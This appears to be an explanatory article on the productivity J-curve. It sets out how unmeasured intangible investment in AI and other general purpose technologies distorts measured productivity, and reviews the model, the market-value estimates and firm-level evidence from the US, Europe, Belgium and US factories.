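# The Productivity J-Curve: How Unmeasured Investment in AI Can Distort Productivity Figures

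## How unmeasured investment distorts productivity figures

The productivity J-curve is a hypothesis about how official figures misstate productivity growth while firms adopt a major new technology such as artificial intelligence (AI). In the early years, the figures understate growth because firms put labour and money into training, reorganisation and new processes that statisticians do not count as output. In later years, the figures overstate growth because those uncounted assets help produce goods and services that statisticians do count.

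Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Economists calculate TFP growth as a residual, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output. Any error in measuring output or capital therefore ends up in the residual, which Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. The J-curve is primarily a claim about TFP growth.

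The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson first described the curve in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), a chapter that began as a paper for a September 2017 conference. They then set out a full model in a working paper, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), derived it differently in a January 2020 revision, and published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (2021). The curve is named for the shape of the error over time, which dips below zero and then climbs above it. The economist Larry Summers suggested the analogy with an older J-curve in international trade. When a currency loses value, imports become more expensive and the country at first spends more on them, so its trade balance worsens. The balance improves only after consumers and producers have adjusted.

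The hypothesis addresses a puzzle older than AI. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that Solow had noticed one case of a pattern that tends to occur with any general purpose technology, meaning one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further innovation.

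Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their main precedent, electricity, from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats David's figure that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories around 1900, two decades after the light bulb. At least half of US manufacturing plants had no electricity until 1919, about thirty years after the shift to alternating current began. Manufacturers that electrified early mostly wanted cheaper power. The larger gains came when managers abandoned the single central power source and gave each machine its own motor, which let them place machines where the flow of materials required and made assembly lines practical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues remark that this arrangement looks obvious in retrospect, yet it took as long as thirty years to become common.

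A delay of this kind explains why the benefits of a technology arrive late, but it does not by itself make the productivity figures wrong. According to the J-curve theory, firms also build valuable assets during the delay, many of which national accounts leave out.

### What the accounts miss

Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as trained staff, redesigned processes and software. Statisticians count some of it, including software, but miss much of the rest. *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020) lists corporate culture, workforce training, business processes and branding among the assets that companies do not document on their balance sheets. Unmeasured intangible investment is the spending or effort that builds such assets but does not appear as investment in the national accounts.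 This investment can be large. According to the 2019 chapter by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, firms that install large enterprise-planning systems almost always spend several times more on training and process redesign than on the hardware and software.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces $100,000 of goods a year, so its output is $10 million. To use a new technology, the firm moves 10 workers from production to redesigning its processes. Measured output falls to $9 million, and because the firm still employs 100 people, its measured labour productivity falls by 10%. But if the new processes are worth as much as the goods the firm gave up, it has also produced a $1 million asset, and its total output is still $10 million.

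The next year, the 10 workers go back to production and the new processes come into use. Output rises to $10.2 million. A statistician finds 13% more output from the same number of workers and machines, and attributes the whole increase to TFP growth. But most of the increase comes from moving 10 people back to work whose output is measured, and the remaining $200,000 is the return on the new processes, which the firm had already paid for.

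Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, compares this with construction. If the firm had set the same employees to put up an office building, standard accounting would have counted the building as investment output, and measured productivity would not have dipped. The building would later have counted as capital, so its contribution would not have ended up in the residual. Standard accounting leaves a new organisational structure out of output while the firm is building it and out of inputs afterwards.

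In the example, the firm's productivity fell only in the records, which is why Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, calls the curve a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon". Firms can also lose real output while they install a technology, for instance if the redesign disrupts the other 90 workers, and some writers call that pattern a productivity J-curve too.

Uncounted investment also lowers measured labour productivity, because some of what workers produce is left out of output. Companies put about $80 billion into autonomous vehicles between 2014 and 2017 while selling almost nothing to consumers. In the 2019 chapter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that if all of that investment had taken the form of labour, it would have reduced measured labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year for three years. The missing capital does not distort labour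 productivity later, because that measure divides output by hours alone. A rise in capital per hour worked, which economists call capital deepening, does raise output per hour, but it does not raise TFP. When the capital is intangible and unmeasured, economists can mistake its effect for TFP growth.

### The model

The standard calculation begins with a production function, Y = A × F(K, L), in which measured output Y depends on capital K, labour L and the level of TFP, A. It assumes competitive markets, and it assumes that doubling every input doubles output. Under those conditions each input's share of income shows how much its growth adds to output growth, and TFP growth is what remains:

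gA = gY − (rK/Y) × gK − (wL/Y) × gL

Here g is a growth rate, rK/Y is the share of output paid to capital, and wL/Y is the share paid to labour.

In the January 2020 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues enter intangibles on both sides. Total output becomes measured output plus unmeasured intangible investment, and the stock of intangible capital, U, joins the inputs:

Y + φI = T × G(K, L, U)

The symbol φ is the price of a unit of intangible investment and I is the quantity, so φI is the value of the investment that the accounts leave out. T is the true level of TFP. The equation covers four cases, since measured and unmeasured inputs can each produce measured and unmeasured output. The standard residual correctly handles measured inputs that produce measured output, and it leaves out unmeasured inputs that produce unmeasured output. Distortion arises in the other two cases, when measured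 staff build an unmeasured asset and when an unmeasured asset helps to make measured goods.

Three more symbols are enough to state the size of the error. Let h be unmeasured investment's share of total output, s the income of the intangible stock relative to measured output, and gU the growth rate of that stock. True TFP growth is then

gT = (1 − h) × (gA − s × gU) + h × gI

The first part takes the measured residual and removes what intangible capital contributed as an input. The last part puts back the growth of the investment that nobody counted. Subtracting true growth from measured growth gives the error:

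gA − gT = h × (gA − gI) + (1 − h) × s × gU

The error is the sum of a missing-output term and a missing-input term. The missing-output term is negative whenever unmeasured investment grows faster than measured TFP, and it has more weight when that investment is a larger share of total output. The missing-input term is positive whenever the intangible stock is growing, and it has more weight when the stock earns more income.

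Two invented years show how the balance can shift. Measured TFP grows by 1% in both.

| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Measured TFP growth (gA) | 1% | 1% |
| Unmeasured investment's share of total output (h) | 2% | 5% |
| Growth of unmeasured investment (gI) | 50% | 2% |
| Income of the intangible stock relative to measured output (s) | 0.8% | 6% |
| Growth of the intangible stock (gU) | 40% | 8% |
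| Missing-output term, in percentage points | −0.98 | −0.05 |
| Missing-input term, in percentage points | +0.31 | +0.46 |
| Error, in percentage points | −0.67 | +0.41 |
| True TFP growth | 1.67% | 0.59% |

In the early year, firms are building intangible assets rapidly, but the stock is still too small to contribute much. In the late year, they invest a larger share of output, but that investment has almost stopped growing, and the accumulated stock earns a noticeable part of national income. Official productivity growth is 1% in both years, although true growth is nearly three times as high in the early year.

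Growth rates matter more than amounts. An economy can devote 5% of its output to unmeasured investment, as in the late year, and have almost no missing-output error in its growth figures if that share is steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same point about output in general, noting that growth rates would be unaffected if statisticians missed exactly the same proportion of the economy in every period.

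### Growth errors and level errors

The formula gives the error in one year's TFP growth. These errors accumulate over time into an error in the level of TFP, which can have the opposite sign from the current year's growth error.

Suppose the early year in the table repeats for ten years. True TFP is then almost 7% above measured TFP. If conditions then switch to those of the late year, measured growth becomes too high, but the measured level stays too low for about sixteen years, until the overstated growth closes the gap. The gap is widest when the error in measured growth passes through zero, changing from understatement to overstatement. During those sixteen years, a critic who says the official figures exaggerate productivity growth and a defender of the technology who says they undervalue what the economy has achieved can both be right.

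In this later stretch, the harvest phase, earlier unmeasured investment yields measured output. A pickup in official productivity growth then partly reflects work that firms did years before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the level gap to shrink in the very long run, because investors would not keep building intangible assets unless the services of those assets repaid the resources that went into them, plus a return.

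### Why the shape is likely but not certain

The error formula holds for any path of investment, and the shape of the curve depends on that path, so the formula alone does not imply a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and base the J shape on an economic argument about the order of events. Firms have to produce a new kind of asset before they can use it. At first, therefore, investment in the asset grows quickly while the stock and its income are close to zero, and the missing-output term is larger. As the stock builds up and investment levels off, the missing-input term becomes larger.

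The invented economy in the appendix to the 2019 chapter shows how the error in measured productivity depends on the path of investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that net investment in a new kind of capital rises from 1 to 250 over five periods and then falls back to zero by the twelfth, while the stock grows from 10 to 1,275. With these figures, the chapter's simpler version of the formula gives an error of about −0.6 percentage points in each of the first two periods after the start, roughly zero in the third, and a peak of about +0.3 in the sixth, after which it fades. The errors trace a J, but that shape follows from the assumed rise and fall of investment.

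Actual investment might not follow that path. In the first years of a technology, the intangible stock might grow faster than investment in it, which would reverse the sign of the error, although the amounts would be too small to matter much. Firms might use intangible assets largely to make more intangible assets, in which case the missing input and the missing output would offset each other. A technology that keeps improving could also lead firms to accelerate investment again before the first wave has paid off, which would deepen the dip.

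How the process ends is less clear than the stylised curve suggests. The October 2018 draft says the error disappears once investment and capital reach a steady state. The introduction to the January 2020 revision says some error in growth can persist even in the long run, but the revision's conclusion says none remains. Syverson's 2022 slides use more careful wording, saying that the mismeasurement "stabilizes".

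When unmeasured investment and the intangible stock grow at the same constant rate, the missing-output and missing-input terms cancel only for particular values of the shares. If both grow by 3% a year for ever, and h, s and measured TFP growth stay at their late-year values of 5%, 6% and 1%, the missing-output term is −0.10 points and the missing-input term is +0.17, which leaves a constant error of +0.07. That is far too small to show up in a debate about an economic boom or slump, but over enough decades it would carry the measured level of TFP past the true one.

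### From the formula to the data

The model is also difficult to apply to a real economy because its formula takes capital's share of income as known, and statisticians rarely observe it. They usually estimate labour's share and assign the rest to measured capital. When the economy has unmeasured intangibles, this method is wrong, and its error partly offsets the J-curve's distortion of TFP growth in both phases. Early on, it understates measured capital's contribution, which raises measured TFP growth and offsets some of the understatement. Later, it credits measured capital with income that intangible assets earned, which lowers measured TFP growth and offsets some of the overstatement.

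Brynjolfsson and colleagues correct for the shortcut and add one simplifying assumption, that intangible capital grows at the same rate as measured capital because firms have to install the two together. The expression for true growth then shrinks to

gT = (1 − h) × gA + h × (gI − gK)

The error in measured TFP growth now depends on how fast unmeasured investment grows relative to the capital stock. If it grows fast enough relative to the capital stock, official figures understate TFP growth. If the two grow at the same rate, official figures overstate TFP growth by h × gA, or 0.05 percentage points when h is 5% and measured growth is 1%. *The Productivity J-Curve* treats this case as free of error, which is close enough for practical purposes.

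"The Productivity J-Curve" uses this version to calculate adjusted productivity, which adds estimated unmeasured intangibles to both output and inputs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the value of h, which no national account contains. The paper infers h from the stock market, reasoning that investors pay for a firm's intangible assets even when accountants do not record them.

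## Estimates for research, computer hardware and software

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer intangible capital from share prices by estimating how much market value is associated with each dollar of a recorded asset. Suppose that companies buying $1 million of computers typically also spend $1 million training staff to use them. Their accounts list only the computers as an asset, but their share prices also reflect the value of the training. Across many such companies, each extra dollar of computers will be associated with about two extra dollars of market value.

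The intangible multiplier is the stock-market value associated with one dollar of a measured asset. A multiplier of 2 means that each recorded dollar comes with one unrecorded dollar of intangible capital. The method deliberately uses omitted-variable bias, which statisticians usually try to remove. When a regression leaves out a relevant variable, that variable's effect shows up in the coefficients of the variables correlated with it. The method therefore cannot detect intangible assets that are uncorrelated with recorded ones.

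### The multiplier for research

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on individual firms for only one of the three technologies, research and development (R&D). Their panel covered US listed companies from 1961 to 2017, with about 268,000 yearly observations. They regressed each firm's market value on its total assets and its stock of past R&D spending. In half of the regressions they added a stock of past selling, general and administrative expenses, which economists often use as a stand-in for organisational capital.

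| Comparison | R&D coefficient | R&D coefficient with administrative stock included |
|---|---|---|
| All firms and years | 2.73 | 1.75 |
| Firms in the same industry and year | 2.84 | 1.95 |
| Allowing for fixed differences between firms and between years | 2.16 | 1.51 |

The coefficient on total assets was within 2% of 1 in every version, so investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at about a dollar. They valued a dollar of R&D at between $1.51 and $2.84. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that each dollar of R&D comes with roughly $1 of intangible capital, or as much as $2.50 if the administrative stock counts as a recorded asset of the same kind.

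They had no comparable firm data for hardware and software, so they assumed a multiplier of 10. They were guided by a 2002 article in which Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang estimated that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. The assumed multiplier implies that for every dollar firms invest in software, they invest another $9 that the national accounts miss.

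### From multipliers to productivity

The multiplier makes it possible to calculate h, unmeasured investment's share of total output, in the working formula:

gT = (1 − h) × gA + h × (gI − gK)

For gI, the growth of unmeasured investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the growth of the recorded investment it accompanies.

Suppose firms' recorded investment in a technology equals 1% of measured output and grows by 8% a year, while capital grows by 3% and measured TFP by 1%. With a multiplier of 10, unmeasured investment is 9% of measured output, h is about 8.3%, and true TFP growth is 1.33%. With a multiplier of 2, h is about 1% and true TFP growth is 1.04%, which is too close to the measured 1% for the error to matter.

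Official figures understate productivity growth only when investment grows faster than capital by more than the rate of measured TFP growth. A sentence after the formula in the 2020 text mistakenly reverses this relationship, describing adjusted growth as higher when capital grows fast relative to intangible investment. That sentence contradicts both the formula and the paper's results for software.

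Adding up the yearly corrections gives the gap between adjusted and measured TFP levels.

| Intangibles linked to | Multiplier | Adjusted TFP level compared with measured | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Estimated for each year | −1.6% | End of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | +3.2% | End of 2016 |
| Software | 10, assumed | +12.4% | Start of 2017 |
| All three | As above | +11.3% | End of 2004 |
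| All three | As above | +15.9% | End of 2017 |

In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the combined gap at 15.9% for 2004 and 22% for 2017, so the 15.9% figure has circulated for two different years.

R&D has almost no J-curve, even though firms spend heavily on it and its multiplier is well above 1. Firms have invested in R&D at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the errors from uncounted output and uncounted inputs nearly cancel.

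For computer hardware, by contrast, measured and adjusted TFP began to diverge noticeably in the 1990s, when firms were buying computers rapidly. After the dot-com bust, hardware investment slowed and official figures began to overstate TFP growth. Investment then recovered for a few years and slowed again at the start of the 2008 recession. By the end of the data, official figures overstated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

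This looks like a harvest phase, but the working formula cannot show whether firms were benefiting from their earlier intangible investment. It assumes that intangible capital grows at the same rate as measured capital, so only a change in investment can turn an understatement into an overstatement. A slump in computer purchases would therefore produce the same result even if the earlier training and reorganisation had been wasted.

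Software accounts for most of the combined gap because investment in it has grown faster than other investment for most of the period since the 1990s. The three-year average understatement of TFP growth reached about 1.25 percentage points at the end of the 1990s, fell to almost zero by 2010, and rose to 0.30 percentage points by the end of 2016. In terms of the TFP level, software was still in the accumulation phase when the data ended.

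### The slowdown after 2004

US productivity growth fell sharply after 2004. If measured TFP had kept its earlier pace, with labour and capital unchanged, GDP at the end of 2017 would have been about $3.5 trillion higher. The adjustment makes the slowdown worse rather than explaining the shortfall, despite the 15.9% gap between adjusted and measured TFP.

| Average annual TFP growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown, in percentage points |
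|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 |
| Adjusted | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 |
| Adjusted minus measured, in percentage points | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Official figures understated growth in both periods, but by more in the first, so correcting them makes the slowdown larger. Unmeasured intangibles could account for the whole slowdown only if official figures had understated growth after 2004 by 1.80 percentage points a year, nearly six times the estimate.

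Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this result and make two points about it. First, their calculation holds the hardware and software multiplier constant. If firms have recently built more intangible capital per dollar of recorded investment, the recent understatement is larger than they estimate. They add that the multiplier could equally have fallen, which would deepen the slowdown. Second, the missing assets can be large even if they do not explain the slowdown. Trillions of dollars of intangible capital can be absent from the accounts, but most of the gap in levels had already opened by 2004 and so drops out of a comparison of growth rates.

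In a 2017 article, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson had already questioned a related explanation, that output statistics might fail to capture the value of new digital products. He pointed out that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how heavily they produced or used digital technology.

### Objections to the multiplier

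The calculation assumes perfect competition and efficient share prices. If investors pay more for research-intensive firms because those firms face little competition, the regression will count monopoly profits as intangible capital. The coefficient of about 1 on total assets rules out a general overvaluation of everything firms own, but investors could still be paying a premium specific to firms that do research, many of which hold patents. The R&D coefficient falls from 2.73 to 2.16 once the regression allows for permanent differences between firms, so part of the simple estimate reflects the kind of firm that does research rather than the research itself.

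One reply is that some monopoly profit belongs in the value of the asset. *Intangible Capital, TFP Growth and Green Shoots in New Productivity Data* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which an innovator has temporary market power over an invention, and the resulting profit is part of the invention's price. This reply covers profits that come from innovation, but not those a firm earns because it bought its rivals.

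Share prices may also reflect optimism. The R&D multiplier varies substantially from year to year, and the real amount of intangible capital per dollar of research probably varies less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues need prices to be right only on average, and they describe the multiplier as an expected value, discounted for time and risk. But if investors were too optimistic about computers for a long period, the method would count their excess optimism as intangible capital.

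Another problem is adjustment costs, the output a firm loses while it installs new capital and changes how it works. A competitor would have to bear the same losses to catch up, so investors may pay extra for a firm that has already borne them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the multiplier includes these costs and count them as a kind of intangible asset. The estimates therefore combine output that statisticians missed with output that firms never produced, and the two cannot be separated.

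The multiplier of 10 is the weakest number in the exercise, and the headline figures of 11.3% and 15.9% depend on it. The central estimate is 12 with a standard error of 4, which, taken at face value, gives a range of about 4 to 20. But 10 is below the central estimate, and a 2016 study by Adam Saunders and Brynjolfsson found similar values. The paper also recalculates the hardware and software effects with multipliers of 5, 3 and 2 so that readers can choose. Even with low multipliers, the software gap is noticeable and growing.

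The assumption that intangible and measured capital grow alike is a bigger problem for software than for R&D. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend it by arguing that firms have to install the two together, and that the economy has always contained a lot of unmeasured intangible capital, such as the know-how that spread with literacy. But if firms' unmeasured investment in software projects grows faster than total capital for twenty years, the stock of those intangibles probably will too. The fuller version of the formula would then subtract an amount for the extra input, and the 12.4% gap would shrink.

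### Counting the spending directly

Economists can avoid using share prices by adding up what firms spend on intangible assets. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel developed the standard list of these assets in the 2000s. It includes items that national accounts already treat as investment, such as software and R&D, and adds others such as design, branding, staff training and organisational change. Bontadini and colleagues apply the list to the European Union, the UK, the US and Japan, using a database that covers 38 industries from 1995 to 2020.

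For the US, the additional items double the recorded rate of intangible investment. Including them raises the level of labour productivity in 2019 by 10.7%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 15.9% for TFP, because any addition to output raises labour productivity, but calculating TFP growth also involves subtracting the contribution of the added capital's services.

The two approaches give different results for the slowdown. Bontadini and colleagues find that counting all intangibles makes the US slowdown in labour productivity between 1995–2007 and 2010–2019 about 0.2 points milder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use different periods and a different measure of productivity, which could explain some of the discrepancy. Intangible assets also became cheaper relative to other goods after the financial crisis, so the same spending bought more real investment and raised growth in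 the later period. Neither result supports the idea that the slowdown was mostly an illusion.

Researchers who use spending data must decide which expenses build lasting assets and estimate the work that firms do in-house. But these data value training at what firms spend on it, regardless of what investors think of the company. Bontadini and colleagues accept the logic of the J-curve and regard the effect as temporary, fading as investment in the new assets and the income from them come into balance.

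### Evidence from other countries

In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether the US results hold elsewhere, using data on listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US from 2006 to 2020. They regressed each firm's value on its buildings, machinery, R&D and software from the previous year, and added organisational capital in a second version. Unlike Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they estimated a multiplier for software instead of assuming one.

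They found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software, and by up to 1.6 points in 2019 for software, R&D and organisational capital combined. The effects were much smaller elsewhere. The software error in Germany and the UK stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period, and the combined curve for Japan was nearly flat. R&D made little difference in any country, which agrees with the earlier US estimate.

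The regression uses estimates of each firm's software rather than direct observations. Bounfour and colleagues multiplied each firm's total assets by the average software share in its industry, then added an allowance for subscriptions, which they took from a Japanese survey and applied to all five countries. Among firms in the same industry, the software figure therefore mostly reflects size.

Some coefficients came out below 1, which would mean that investors valued an asset at less than it cost. Bounfour and colleagues treated these as anomalies and replaced them, along with coefficients that were not statistically significant, with the estimate for all five countries together. This procedure is one-sided because it discards evidence against hidden intangibles and keeps evidence for them. But it probably did not create the contrast between the US and the other countries. None of the US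 coefficients for intangibles needed replacing, so the substitutions could only raise estimates for the other countries, and those stayed low. Setting the low coefficients to exactly 1 did not change the conclusions either. Puzzlingly, the article attributes the flat software curves of France and Japan to coefficients below 1, which its own rule should have replaced.

The size of the US effect is less certain than its sign. In a December 2024 draft, Bounfour and colleagues estimated that the peak US understatement from software was 1.2 points, and that the software multipliers for Germany, the UK and the US were above 16. They had also tried the estimation method that the 2026 article relies on, but set it aside because the results failed the method's statistical tests. For the published version, they chose specifications that passed.

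Bounfour and colleagues conclude that official figures may have exaggerated the productivity slowdown of the 2010s, but their data start in 2006 and so cannot establish this. Official figures exaggerate a slowdown only if they understate productivity growth by more in the later period than in the earlier one, as the US calculation for 1995–2017 showed.

### Evidence from Belgian invoices

Researchers can use tax records to observe intangible investment firm by firm, including in companies with no share price. Belgian businesses must report their yearly sales to each business customer. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, used these reports for 2002–2019 to work out how much each firm bought from suppliers of software, research, design, advertising, training and consultancy. They added survey data on firms' own R&D. They estimate that an extra euro of intangible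 capital raises a firm's yearly output by 0.98 euros, compared with 0.16 euros for tangible capital.

Firms tend to buy intangibles in bursts. Bijnens and colleagues defined a burst as a year in which a firm's purchases of intangibles, relative to its average total costs, were at least three times their usual level. Of about 200,000 firms, 97,000 had at least one burst. The researchers then measured the gap between measured TFP and TFP adjusted for intangibles, and compared it between firms that had just had their first burst and firms whose first burst came at least seven years later.

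Conventional figures understated the TFP of the investing firms by about 3% over seven years, a large error when measured TFP grew by only 1% a year on average. The effect was strongest in small and young firms and in those with little physical capital. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that these firms take longer to absorb new intangible assets.

The adjusted figure counts intangible purchases as investment instead of running costs, so some understatement was bound to appear in the years when those purchases jump. It is more informative that the gap lasted seven years, with no sign on average of the later overstatement that would complete a J. The 3% is an average across firms with a median of two employees, so it does not translate directly into an error in national TFP, which depends mainly on larger firms and on how many of them invest at the same time.

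## Productivity losses in firms that adopt AI

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's J-curve is an error in measured productivity, but many later writers use the name for a real, temporary loss of output in firms that adopt AI. If the loss is real, official figures that show a fall in productivity are correct.

A firm can have uncounted investment and a real productivity loss at the same time. In the earlier example, moving 10 of a firm's 100 workers to process redesign cut measured output from $10 million to $9 million but created a $1 million asset. Suppose the redesign also disrupts the other 90 workers, who now produce $95,000 of goods each instead of $100,000. Measured output falls to $8.55 million. Of the $1.45 million shortfall, $1 million is uncounted investment and $450,000 is output lost to the disruption.

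Sales and headcount data cannot distinguish a measurement error from a real loss of productivity, because both reduce measured output per worker. If the whole dip were a measurement error, adding the value of the new processes to output would remove it, and the people still in production would be as efficient as before. A real loss would remain after that correction and would also be visible on the factory floor, in signs such as idle machines, rejected parts or half-finished goods waiting for the next stage.

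### Evidence from US factories

The most detailed evidence of real losses comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mandatory US Census Bureau survey in which about 28,500 factories reported how they used AI in 2021. Brynjolfsson is one of its four authors, so the study is not an independent test of the J-curve, although it explains the dip differently from his earlier work.

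The survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. It asked about business functions, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and about technologies, such as machine vision and automated guided vehicles. About 23% of factories used AI. McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index and estimated what happens when a factory's index is one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely factories differ.

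McElheran and colleagues found that one standard deviation more AI use in factories was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, industry, management practices, staff education, other digital technology and the capital stock. Without these controls, factories that use more AI produce more, but they also tend to be larger, and the advantage disappears after adjusting for just size and industry.

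That estimate could be too small. Well-run factories may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide a loss, and imprecise survey answers tend to shrink any estimated effect. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much AI a factory uses but is otherwise unrelated to its productivity. Their instrument was whether the factory's manager left "lack of AI expertise" off the list of barriers to using AI. Factories without this barrier used slightly more AI. If that is the only reason their productivity differed from other factories', the difference can be used to estimate AI's effect. This method gives a TFP loss of about 44% and a profit loss of about $11 million, roughly the average factory's entire profit.

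McElheran and colleagues also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms with their own earlier performance. They assumed that almost no firm used AI in 2012, measured how productivity had changed by 2017, and followed the firms' growth to 2021.

| Comparison | Period | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Between factories, with controls | 2021 | TFP 1.3% lower |
| Between factories, instrumented | 2021 | TFP 44% lower |
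| Within firms over time | 2012–2017 | TFP 1.9% lower |
| Later growth of firms using AI in 2017 | 2017–2021 | Employment 0.8% higher, revenue 0.5% higher, labour productivity 0.3% higher |

The later gains, totalled over four years, are much smaller than the earlier loss. Labour productivity and TFP are different measures, so the figures do not add up exactly, but a firm that loses 1.9% and regains 0.3% has not recovered. Growth was faster after the dip, but this does not show that the average adopter ended up ahead. McElheran and colleagues did not know the year each firm adopted AI, and they say they cannot tell when the gains exceed the losses.

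### Signs of disruption

McElheran and colleagues looked for adjustment costs in the factories. In their instrumented estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI added $2.9 million to the yearly change in work in progress (goods started but not finished). It also raised the number of industrial robots by about 50% and reduced the number of workers by about 43%.

Many US manufacturers follow "lean" methods, which keep stocks of half-finished goods low so that faults are found quickly. A build-up of these goods suggests that the stages of production are no longer well coordinated. The extra robots suggest that factories were rebuilding physical processes as well as installing software. The fall in employment could reflect automation or staff reorganization. Firms that had used AI by 2017 later hired faster than others.

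The losses were concentrated in older businesses. When firms are compared with their own past, the estimates imply that AI raised productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it in older ones. Firms that were trying to enter new markets also lost less. McElheran and colleagues argue that older factories depend more on accumulated routines, which a new system can displace.

McElheran and colleagues found that AI displaced management practices in factories at least 25 years old. Those that used more AI had weaker practices, especially reviews of performance figures by ordinary workers and staff awareness of production targets. Using other researchers' estimates of how much these practices affect productivity, McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping them would reduce total factor productivity by about 32%. Older factories' total loss was 68%, so they conclude that the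 abandoned practices explain roughly half of it.

That share is probably too high. After a 32% loss, other causes would have to remove more than half of the remaining productivity to bring the total loss to 68%. On a logarithmic scale, where successive losses can be added, the management practices account for about a third. An April 2025 abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* also gave one-third. The 68% estimate comes from a regression that already controls for management practices, so it is unclear how much of that loss the practices can explain.

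Losses at one factory can also overstate the loss to the firm that owns it. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories had about 40% higher labour productivity when other factories in the same firm used AI.

### "Not just mismeasurement"

In their July 2025 abstract, McElheran and colleagues attributed the early losses to "costly adjustment". By December they had added "(not just mismeasurement)", and they kept the phrase for a July 2026 conference. In the introduction to the December version, they make the stronger claim that the losses reflect disruption "rather than primarily" mismeasurement.

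Some of the productivity loss is probably real, because correcting the accounts for unmeasured investment would not remove unfinished goods or restore an abandoned routine. McElheran and colleagues did not measure how much staff time went into training and redesign or calculate adjusted productivity, so they cannot say whether unmeasured investment or real losses explain more of the decline.

The boundary between a loss and an investment also depends on definitions. McElheran and colleagues describe an AI system that tests new settings on a production line. Some trials reduce output, which is a real loss, but the factory gains knowledge of which settings work best. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson treat adjustment costs of this kind as part of intangible investment.

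### How reliable the estimates are

The 44% figure depends on a small difference in AI use. Factories whose managers did not report a lack of expertise had an AI index only 0.08 standard deviations higher than other factories, and their value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other bought-in inputs) was about 6% lower. The instrumented estimate for labour productivity divides the difference in value added by the difference in the AI index, which multiplies the 6% gap by about 12, including any part of it that is unrelated to AI.

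The gap could instead reflect which managers named a lack of expertise as a barrier. Only 12% did, and a manager who had never seriously considered AI would have had little reason to. If the 12% ran more ambitious and productive factories than the rest, the method would show a loss even if AI had caused none.

McElheran and colleagues tested the instrument on two groups in which it did not predict AI use: workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single factory. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI, it should not predict productivity in these groups either, and they found no statistically significant relationship. However, the margins of error in both groups are wide enough to include a gap of 6%, so the test could have missed an effect that does not come through AI.

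Even with a perfect instrument, the 44% estimate would apply only to factories whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, not to a typical adopter. These factories made up about 3% of the sample, by McElheran and colleagues' estimate, and were much less likely than average to be highly digitalised. The 44% estimate has also changed between versions. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* gives an earlier figure of around 60 percentage points. In the December version, McElheran and colleagues say they are not offering a definitive causal estimate.

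The losses of 1% to 2% from the other comparisons do not depend on the instrument, so they are a better guide to the average firm. They could still reflect struggling firms turning to AI for help. McElheran and colleagues report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) that earlier productivity did not predict AI use, which makes that explanation less likely.

The estimates of later gains have a different weakness, because they cover only firms still in the data in 2021. If AI projects drove the weakest adopters out of business, the average among the remaining firms would rise even if none had improved. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of later growth are probably too favourable for this kind of reason.

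Studies of other countries have not found the same dip. The Dais' *Waiting for Takeoff* found no significant relationship between Canadian firms' adoption of AI in 2020 and 2021 and their TFP one to two years later. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI raised labour productivity in EU firms by 4% without reducing employment. They attribute the gain to capital deepening, which can raise labour productivity even if TFP stays flat or falls.

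### A disputed J-curve in US banks

A study of US banks illustrates how easily researchers can find a J-curve in unsuitable data. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimates that adopting generative AI reduced banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points and interprets the fall as the early phase of a J-curve. This estimate compares 10 adopters with 36 other banks, although the full dataset covers 809 institutions.

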